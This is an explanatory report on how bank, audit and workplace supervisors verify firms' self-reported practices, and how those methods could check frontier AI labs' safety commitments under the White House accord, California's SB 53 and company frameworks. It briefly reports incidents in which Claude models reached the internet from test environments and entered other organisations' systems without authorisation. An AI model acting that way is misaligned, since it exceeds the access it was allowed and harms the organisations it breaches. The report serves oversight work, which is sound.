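# Checking self-reported safety practices: how supervisors do it and what could be used for frontier AI companies

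## What supervisors check, and what frontier AI companies have promised

Supervision is the continuous checking of firms against rules or commitments. In banking, for example, a legislature passes a law, an agency fills in the detail, and a supervisor then spends years checking whether each bank does what the law requires and what the bank says it does. Factories, aircraft makers and hospitals have supervisors too. Much of what supervisors know about a firm comes from the firm's own questionnaire answers, annual returns, published reports and signed declarations. A self-report is any statement a firm makes about its own practices, and testing self-reports is a large part of a supervisor's work.

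Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 they have made many promises about safety, mostly in voluntary pledges or in documents they wrote themselves. To find out whether a lab keeps its promises, outsiders mostly have to read what the lab publishes. Bank supervisors have long dealt with this problem, and parts of their method may also work for AI labs.

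### Why supervisors depend on self-reports

One reason is the number of firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of around 35,500 financial firms in Britain, according to *Supervision*, a page on its methods. A team that checked one firm every working day, or about 250 a year, would need about 142 years to check them all. So the FCA groups firms with similar business models into portfolios, agrees a strategy for each market and acts against the firms that pose the greatest harm. It also collects information from people the firms do not control, such as consumers, members of parliament and whistleblowers. For a typical firm in a typical year, though, the FCA has to rely mostly on what the firm reports about itself.

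The other reason is that the firm holds the information. A bank knows its customers, its staff and the quirks of its software, while an outsider sees what the bank produces on request. A self-report can mislead even when nobody lies. A compliance manager at head office may describe the procedure as it appears in the manual and believe that branches follow it, while the branches skip steps on busy days.

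Supervisors of frontier AI would have few companies to check. Six signed the main American safety pledge of 2026, and one competent team could visit all six within a few months. Lack of information is a bigger problem, because few people outside the labs understand how the labs train and test their models, and the labs guard the details as trade secrets. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says the newspaper had seen company emails. OpenAI now faces a class action over the breach.

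President Trump gave the complexity of the models as a reason to let the companies police themselves. Duball quotes him as telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." But complexity alone does not justify self-policing. A large bank's trading book is also very hard for an outsider to examine, and bank supervisors responded by hiring specialists and demanding records.

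### Four ways to test a claim

Suppose a bank tells its supervisor that before it opens an account for any new customer, its staff establish who the customer is and where the money comes from. The supervisor has four main ways to check whether this is true.

In a thematic review, a supervisor examines the same issue at many firms at once. For example, it might ask forty banks how they vet customers and request the same evidence from each, including the number of applicants they turned away last year. If thirty-nine banks turned away between one and three per cent of applicants and one turned away nobody, the supervisor would have a reason to look more closely at that bank, though its customers may just be unusually respectable. The FCA considers such reviews a significant part of its approach, and its specialist teams carry them out through desk work and site visits.

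A deep dive then examines one issue at one firm, using evidence that is not public. Here the supervisor would ask the bank for its internal audit reports on vetting, the minutes of the committee that discussed them, and any emails about a backlog.

During an on-site inspection, examiners visit the bank and inspect its systems. One sits beside a clerk who is opening an account and asks what happens if the clerk leaves the "source of funds" box empty. If the software moves to the next screen, the bank's claim about "every" customer depends on the clerk being diligent.

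A file review checks individual records. The reviewer obtains a list of all accounts the bank opened last year (the population), draws sixty at random and checks each for a completed vetting record. An account without one is an exception. Three exceptions in sixty would contradict the claim that the bank vets every new customer and suggest that it fails to vet roughly one in twenty.

### Compliance, adequacy and outcome

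All four methods can be used to check compliance, meaning whether the firm did what it said. A firm can comply and still fail on adequacy (whether what it did was enough) and outcome (whether harm decreased).

Suppose the same bank's written policy tells staff to copy each customer's passport and compare the name with a sanctions list. A file review finds that staff did both in all sixty files, so the bank complies fully with its policy. But the policy has no step for customers that are companies. When a company applies, the clerk copies the passport of whichever director turns up and never asks who owns the business. A trafficker who hires a director with a clean record gets an account, so the policy is inadequate. Over the next year the trafficker moves millions through the bank, and the outcome is no better than if the bank had no policy.

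The three questions need different evidence. To judge compliance, a checker needs the promise and the records, and can often manage without deep knowledge of money laundering. To judge adequacy, the checker needs a standard from outside the firm and someone expert enough to apply it, and experts may disagree. To judge outcome, the checker has to count the harm and estimate how much would have happened anyway. This is feasible for card fraud, which happens every day, but nearly impossible for rare disasters, because most firms would go a year without one whether their safeguards were good or bad. A firm may also break its own rules all year and, by luck, do no damage.

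The severe risks that frontier labs write about, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, are among the rare disasters. A lab could run every test it had promised and publish every result, and the tests could still miss what the model can do. Smaller incidents give some evidence about outcomes. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These cases show that containment failed. To judge whether a company also broke a promise, a checker would need the exact wording of any promise it had made about its test environments.

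### The companies' own safety frameworks

The oldest promises are in safety frameworks, which the companies wrote for themselves to set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Usually, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help towards a chemical weapon, and undertakes to test new models for it. If a model reaches that level of capability, the company says it will put specified safeguards in place before going further.

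As voluntary documents, these frameworks give outsiders no right to check anything. The company writes the promise, runs the tests, interprets the results and may revise the text when it becomes inconvenient. Some companies invite outside evaluators, on terms the two sides negotiate. State law has since attached a legal duty to the frameworks, but the companies still write them.

### The White House accord

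On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page pledge at the White House. The press mostly calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI of any kind), while Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any developer from outside the United States.

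Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up. The first is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. These controls should also keep models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems.

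The accord's plan is much like the way banks have long arranged their own controls. But a bank also has a public supervisor with a legal right to see what the internal team, the auditor and the board committee read. The accord gives nobody that role. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out the standards among themselves.

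The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but for now the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it.

Commentators who disagree about the accord's merits describe it in similar terms. Wheeler (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, calls it a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start".

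The September text gave no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists each deadline. The December list of companies names SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX now owns xAI.

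| Commitment of September 2026 | Date agreed in December 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How demanding "minimum" is |
| Internal team to check the controls | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Its size, and its power to hold up a release |
| Independent external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish, and whether outsiders will see the result |
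| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord | Whether the company has broken its word if the committee does not meet |

Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work without a settled text to audit against. The hiring deadline is also the easiest promise to check, because the only question is whether the company has signed a contract by 1 January. A company would meet the deadline equally well by hiring an excellent auditor with wide access or a weak one allowed to see very little.

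The task force is the closest the accord has to an overseer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the US securities regulator, chairs it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in October. It can convene the companies and agree on dates with them. But the pledges are voluntary, as Stan points out, and a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

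A different federal body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does test models. Its agreements with AI companies allow it to evaluate models before release and assess them afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists this testing among the existing building blocks of a safety regime, together with earlier White House pledges and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The EU's AI Office has its own powers to enforce the Act.

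CAISI can learn that a model is good at finding security holes by evaluating it, but not whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework or whether anyone acted on the results. Outsiders also have trouble judging how strict the federal vetting is. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and that only a select group of companies knows the details.

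### State law and "trust but verify"

Binding duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The idea behind the law is called "trust but verify". The California Report on Frontier AI Policy first applied this idea to frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer (lead writer), Marta Ziosi and others, gives the fullest account of how it should work in practice.

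The argument starts from the dilemma that AI changes so fast that a legislature which acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to address this by making companies produce evidence. The "trust" half lets them design their own risk management, because they hold most of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. The "verify" half is meant to let government bodies check the companies' claims about the risks and how well their safeguards work. Legislators can then write later laws with better information.

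In outline, the statute covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a set threshold of computing power. They must publish their frameworks and comply with them. If they make a material change to a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not make materially false statements about how they are carrying out their frameworks. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full text for five years, which would let an investigator compare the two versions.

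SB 53 turns a company's own commitments into legal obligations. If a lab's framework says it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, skipping the test breaks the law. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since a commitment to "consider appropriate testing" is very hard to violate. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover but leaves the level of protection largely to the company, so the company's duty is mainly to follow its framework and much less to make that framework adequate. Ziosi et al. treat the level of detail California should expect in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

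Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company for civil penalties, and the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because so much of the evidence is internal. But it creates no inspectorate and requires no outside audit, although Illinois, which has followed California's model, does require an audit. "Verify" is therefore the less developed half of the scheme. The Carnegie study likewise concludes that California will have to strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor to the study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

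New York's counterpart is the RAISE Act, whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can sue as well. New York has also provided for a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services to assess the developers. The department already examines the state's banks and insurers.

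## Turning a commitment into a statement that can be checked

Before anyone can check a safety framework, someone has to turn its sentences into statements that are either true or false. For example, a company's records could show that "We gave 200 employees the full report" is false, but no record would contradict "We take security seriously".

### Who, what, when, trigger and record

A checker starts by asking who must do what, by when, what event triggers the duty, and what record would prove that the company did it. For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and its precautions against them. The public gets a redacted version, and Anthropic promises to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees.

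When a Risk Report is finished, Anthropic must share it. In practice this duty falls on the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who oversees the policy. The policy sets no deadline for sharing, so the checker would write a statement without one: "At least 200 Anthropic employees have had access to the full August 2026 Risk Report." The checker would then compare the access log of the system that holds the report with the staff list, and a count of 187 employees, for example, would make the statement false.

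Anthropic's commitment sets no deadline, so a checker who adds one, such as a week, will report breaches that did not happen. The missing deadline is a weakness in the wording, so it counts against the policy's adequacy rather than Anthropic's compliance.

### What financial auditors ask of a record

Auditors cannot test the claim "these accounts are right" all at once, so they split it into smaller claims called assertions. Three of these apply well to AI companies: occurrence (the recorded event happened), completeness (the record leaves nothing out) and cut-off (the date is right).

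Suppose a lab claims to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and hands over twelve test reports. To check occurrence, the checker picks a report and looks for records that a real test would have produced, such as the model's raw answers and the graders' notes. To check completeness, the checker takes a list of released models that the testing team did not compile, such as one from the billing system, and looks for a report on each model. If the list has thirteen models, the lab either released one untested or lost a report. The checker could not discover this from the twelve reports alone. To check cut-off, the checker compares the time stamp on each test with the model's release date. If a test finished two days after release, the lab did the test but broke its commitment to finish it before release.

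Completeness is hardest to check for models that a lab uses only internally, because outsiders have no list of them. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every public model. They have to cover an internal model only if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research or has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. To check that no required model is missing, an outsider would need a list of all internal models, including those Anthropic left out of the reports.

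Each Risk Report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, and reports may be six months apart. A model that enters internal use the day after a coverage date could therefore be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Anthropic does promise a separate analysis if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30-day deadline for that analysis starts only when Anthropic makes the determination.

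### Attestations and what a signature adds

British financial supervisors often want a named person to answer for a claim. They can get this through an attestation, a signed statement by a named senior person that a stated practice is in place. The FCA's *Attestations* page uses the term slightly more broadly, for a firm's formal statement that it has taken, or will take, an action the FCA requires. In one common type, a senior manager commits to telling the FCA if an emerging risk changes in nature or size.

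The law firm Kingsley Napley says the FCA usually wants the most relevant senior office-holder to sign an attestation, but tends to leave the regulated firm to work out who that is. *Addressing attestations*, published on Mondaq, says that someone who signs a promise about future work should have both the authority and the responsibility to make the change. A head of compliance who cannot delay a launch is therefore the wrong person to attest that no launch will go ahead untested.

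The main benefit of having one person sign a statement is that the signer has a reason to ask for the evidence first. A committee can approve a statement that none of its members has checked. A compliance manager might readily tell a supervisor that all branches follow the manual, but call a few of them before signing a statement that says so. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Personal accountability for senior management* (2014) advised managers to do their due diligence before signing, because of the possible personal and professional consequences. Kingsley Napley thought that a knowingly false attestation could bring enforcement action or even a criminal charge.

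A signed attestation can be false even when the manager is honest, for example if they relied on a faulty spreadsheet. The FCA says it often uses attestations "without our ongoing regulatory involvement", so in many cases no supervisor may check the underlying records. An attestation is more reliable when someone has already checked them, and the FCA has often asked for one after an outside expert has reviewed a firm.

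There is little evidence on how well attestations work. Out-Law News (2014) reported that in August 2014 the FCA's director of supervision promised to use them more consistently, with sign-off by department heads, a central review process and quarterly figures. Mondaq's *Attestations on the rise* reports that the FCA's figures showed growing use, but a count of attestations does not show how many were true.

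Anthropic has an internal procedure that resembles attestation. Its chief executive and its RSO approve each Risk Report and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board. This makes two named people responsible for a judgement, but a judgement is hard to prove wrong. A supervisor could ask the RSO to sign a narrower statement that a single log entry could disprove, such as "The August 2026 Risk Report includes every model we were using for large-scale, fully autonomous research on the report's coverage date."

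### Worked example: four promises taken apart

The table breaks down three promises from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and, for comparison, one from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Promise | What a checker can test | What rests on judgement | What has no stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Publication dates; the coverage date; whether every public model appears | Which internal models pose "significantly" greater risks | Why Anthropic left an internal model out |
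| Anthropic: get an external review if a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted", or if the LTBT asks | Whether the LTBT asked; whether it approved the reviewer; whether the reviewer got the report within a week of the board | Whether a model is highly capable; whether the redactions are significant | Why Anthropic judged the redactions minor |
| Anthropic: commission an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year | The contract, its date and the reviewer's report | How late "approximately" annual may be; which commitments are the "main" ones | Whether outsiders will see the result, since Anthropic does not promise to publish it |
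| OpenAI: before deploying a model with "High" capability, have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Whether the safeguards were in place before deployment | Whether the model reached "High"; how much protection is "sufficient" | A fixed pass mark for the safeguards |

OpenAI promises not to release the model until the safeguards exist. It is easy to check whether the safeguards came before the release, but the standard they must meet is vague. Anthropic's three promises have firmer dates, but they require the company to report and submit to review, and none requires it to hold a model back.

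The trigger for external review needs the most care. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is that Anthropic observes or expects AI to progress twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the difference. "Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

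A report is "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. A report meets this definition if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT thinks it does. Employees who have read the full text can complain, but they cannot trigger a review.

This wording proved hard to apply in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a safety assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the duty to get a review depends on whether a Risk Report covers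 a highly capable *model*. If the company has met the threshold and none of its current models has, it is unclear whether the next report needs an external review.

That report is due by February 2027. A checker should ask Anthropic for its reading in writing before then, because once the report is out the company will know which reading is more convenient. People with inside access have also found the threshold hard to apply. METR, a non-profit evaluator that read the private August report, thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

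A promise can be easy to check without being binding. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it explicitly declines to call hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one set in February 2026. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic would have an in-house method for finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to find such flaws. It would also write a report comparing the two sets of findings. The goal could be checked because it had a deadline, a test and a specified report. In October 2026 Anthropic declared it complete, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. An outsider would still want to see the comparison, because Anthropic graded itself and the test, whether its findings were "more substantial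 in aggregate", calls for judgement.

### What happened when outsiders scored the 2023 promises

The largest attempt to check published AI promises covers an earlier set of White House commitments, which companies signed in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, for a total of 480 company-indicator pairs. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every pair separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

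The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. So for about 47 per cent of the pairs of company and commitment, the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company had kept the commitment. That does not mean the companies broke 47 per cent of their commitments, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company that did everything in private would have scored badly.

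The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 per cent and its results section gives it as 22.9 per cent, but the higher figure cannot be right. None of the other five companies got full marks, so each earned at most two of the three points, and the highest possible average is 10 points out of 48, or 21 per cent. Some low scores may reflect sensible secrecy, because describing defences in detail also helps attackers.

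Scores could also make a company's practices look better than they were. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they had no models that produced them. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them.

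Vague wording caused much of the trouble. One commitment begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which leaves unclear how much power is enough. Even after the team had turned the promises into yes-or-no questions, the two scorers agreed on only 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6 per cent. Random answers would match about half the time, so their agreement was roughly halfway between guessing and perfect. Before a check begins, a supervisor can give two colleagues the draft statement and the same evidence, and rewrite the statement if they reach different answers.

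Asking the companies directly helps only a little. *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. Wang and colleagues describe the replies as brief, and the journalists found less evidence on information sharing and public reporting than on technical measures such as watermarking. Other scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index, grade companies on a wider range of safety practices.

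### When the wording changes

The White House commitments did not change, but Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A checker should judge each act by the version in force at the time, and record separately whether later versions became stronger or weaker.

An episode from 2024 shows why both records matter. Anthropic's original policy required certain evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed, in a review of its own compliance on its policy updates page, that it had finished its most recent set three days late. It explained that the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, and three days probably did no harm. Still, the late tests are an exception under the original policy, while the same delay would have gone unnoticed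 under the next version.

The change from version 2 to version 3 was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's page links to marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but not for this rewrite, so a checker has to compare the texts clause by clause. Williams and Freund made much of this comparison for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

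| Under version 2.2 | Under version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause if necessary | No such commitment | Dropped |
| A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation to the whole industry, at a higher threshold | Weakened |
| Stronger security against theft by states at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry | Weakened |
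| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | The same protections | Kept |
| No regular report on overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months | New |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy: tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a reason that bears directly on self-reporting. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare the opposite. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he accepted that it was responsible for the impression that it had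 bound itself to pause.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. He also objects that the new policy often calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe but lets Anthropic decide whether its own argument is strong. Anthropic can also, he objects, rewrite the text at any time. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They point out that a footnote in version 2 already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They still worry that Anthropic is "grading its own homework".

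The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, and two weeks later it removed the threshold. Karnofsky says he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic had by then voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, so the change was probably not a sudden attempt to avoid the commitment. But outsiders still lost a trigger just as it was about to matter. Declaring a model "highly capable" can now bring in an external reviewer, so Karnofsky's point about pressure still applies to version 3, though more weakly.

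A checker does not have to settle this argument. Version 2.2 governs what Anthropic did up to 23 February 2026, and any breach in that period remains a breach. Rewriting the policy was not a breach, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. The checker should record the pause commitment as "withdrawn", with the date and the company's reasons. A scorecard with only "kept" and "broken" would have no category for a withdrawn commitment, and Anthropic's score might even have improved after it dropped its hardest promise.

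The checker also has to find out which document is legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company that breaks a promise in a voluntary policy therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law. For each statement, the checker should record which document and version it comes from and when that version was in force, and keep a copy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) helps by listing the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report.

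Companies may also make new promises outside any framework. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's current policy leaves it free to pause but does not specify when a pause must end. To check this promise, an outsider would need to know which models count as "advanced", whether a release to selected customers counts as "general", and what Anthropic must show before it resumes.

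## Choosing whom to check, what to check and how often

A lab's promises can easily be split into fifty testable statements, but a small team may have time to check only a dozen in a year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, has a similar problem. It inspects the six largest audit firms every year, but the biggest of them audit hundreds of companies each, and inspectors have time to look at only a few dozen of those audits.

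Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026), inspectors choose which audits to review, partly by risk and partly at random, and the audit firm cannot limit or influence the choice. Anyone checking a frontier AI company would need the same right to choose which promises to check, because a company making that choice would have little reason to pick one it had broken.

### Risk-based and random selection

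In risk-based selection, the checker picks the items where problems seem most likely. PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* lists factors such as economic trends, the size of the audited company, the partner in charge and the results of earlier inspections. In random selection, every item has a known chance of being picked.

Suppose a bank opened 1,000 accounts last year, 100 for companies with complicated foreign owners and 900 for ordinary customers. Staff failed to vet 30 customers in the first group and 18 in the second. A reviewer who checks 50 files from the first group because it is riskier should find about 15 failures, while one who draws 50 from all 1,000 should find two or three. The risk-based reviewer finds far more for the bank to fix. But if she reports that the bank fails to vet 30 per cent of its customers, she greatly overstates the true rate of 4.8 per cent. She also misses all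 18 failures among ordinary customers, and staff who realise that nobody checks those files can stop vetting those customers without being caught.

Readers of PCAOB reports can easily make the same mistake. *Letter to the Editors* (2022), published in The CPA Journal, points out that inspectors chose 37 of the 52 or 53 audits they reviewed at each "Big Four" firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in 2020 because of risk. The 20 per cent deficiency rate therefore came largely from audits already considered risky. The PCAOB's own *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the selected audits are not a representative sample.

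The PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, asked whether some random selection would help the board judge how widespread deficiencies were (Whitehouse, Compliance Week, 2015). By 2021 the board planned to select more audits at random and to examine areas it had often passed over (Center for Audit Quality, *Guide to PCAOB Inspections*, 2021).

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, combines the two methods more tightly. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) describes how the agency uses employers' own injury figures to list workplaces with high or rising rates. Software then draws a random batch of 5 to 50 workplaces from the list. A local office must finish any batch it starts, which makes it hard for inspectors to skip an employer they would rather avoid.

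An employer can stay off a list built on self-reported injuries by hiding injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, has published a warning that targeting by injury rate alone leads OSHA to inspect many firms that comply fully and to miss dangerous firms that report inaccurately. OSHA's programme partly deals with this by also inspecting a random sample of workplaces with low reported rates to check whether their figures are true.

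### When compliance pays

A firm that cares only about money gains from complying when:

cost of complying < (chance of a check) × (chance that the check detects the breach) × (penalty)

Suppose a lab could save $10 million a year by skipping a safety test that it has promised to run. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a check each year, and a 50 per cent chance that the check detects the missing test, the lab has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught each year. The penalty must then exceed $100 million to outweigh the savings, because a lab that skipped the test every year would save that much in the ten years it took, on average, to be caught. Economists usually trace this reasoning to Gary Becker's 1968 essay on crime and punishment.

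The supervisor can lower the necessary penalty by checking more often or more thoroughly. Doubling the chance of a check to 40 per cent lowers it to $50 million, as does keeping the chance at 20 per cent but sending a team that detects every breach. If the supervisor checks every year and never misses a breach, any penalty above $10 million is enough.

The penalty in this calculation includes all the harm to the firm, such as fines, lawsuits and the loss of customers and staff. A company that breaks the White House accord pays no fine, so only the other losses can deter it, and those depend on somebody publishing the breach. A very large fine may deter little, because a firm may doubt that a supervisor would ever impose a penalty big enough to ruin it.

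### Watching past offenders more closely

In practice, many firms comply even when they could expect to save money by not complying. Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) describes this puzzle among firms regulated by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied a significant portion of the time.

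*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offered an explanation in which the supervisor divides firms into an ordinary group and a closely watched one, and moves them between the two according to what it finds. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that complying costs $10 million a year, the law caps the penalty at $40 million and every inspection detects any breach. A firm in the ordinary group has a 10 per cent chance of being inspected each year. If it is caught breaking the rule, it pays nothing but moves to the watched group. There the chance of an inspection is 20 per cent, and a firm caught breaking the rule pays the full $40 million and stays in the group. A firm that passes an inspection returns to the ordinary group.

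| What the firm does | Average cost per year in the long run |
|---|---|
| Always complies | $10 million |
| Never complies, and so ends up in the watched group for good | 20% × $40 million = $8 million |
| Complies only while in the watched group | One year in three × $10 million = about $3.3 million |

A firm that complies only while in the watched group spends an average of ten years in the ordinary group, then five in the watched group, so it complies one year in three. Compliance costs $10 million, more than the expected penalty of $8 million, but the firm complies in the watched group because passing an inspection also returns it to the ordinary group. The supervisor inspects this firm in about 13 per cent of years. If the supervisor put every firm in a single group and inspected at that rate, the expected penalty would be only $5.3 million and the firm would never comply.

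The arrangement fails if compliance costs too much. If compliance costs a firm $30 million a year, complying only while watched costs it $10 million a year on average and never complying costs it $8 million, so it never complies. A supervisor who does not know each firm's costs cannot tell in advance which firms will respond. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result relies heavily on the assumption that firms are identical and their costs are known, and may not hold otherwise.

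In a laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants moved between two such groups. Their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and a simple model of people who reason imperfectly explained the gap. Heyes and Rickman explain the original puzzle differently, suggesting that the agency tolerates breaches in some places in return for better compliance elsewhere. The EPA's experience is therefore consistent with Harrington's model but does not prove it.

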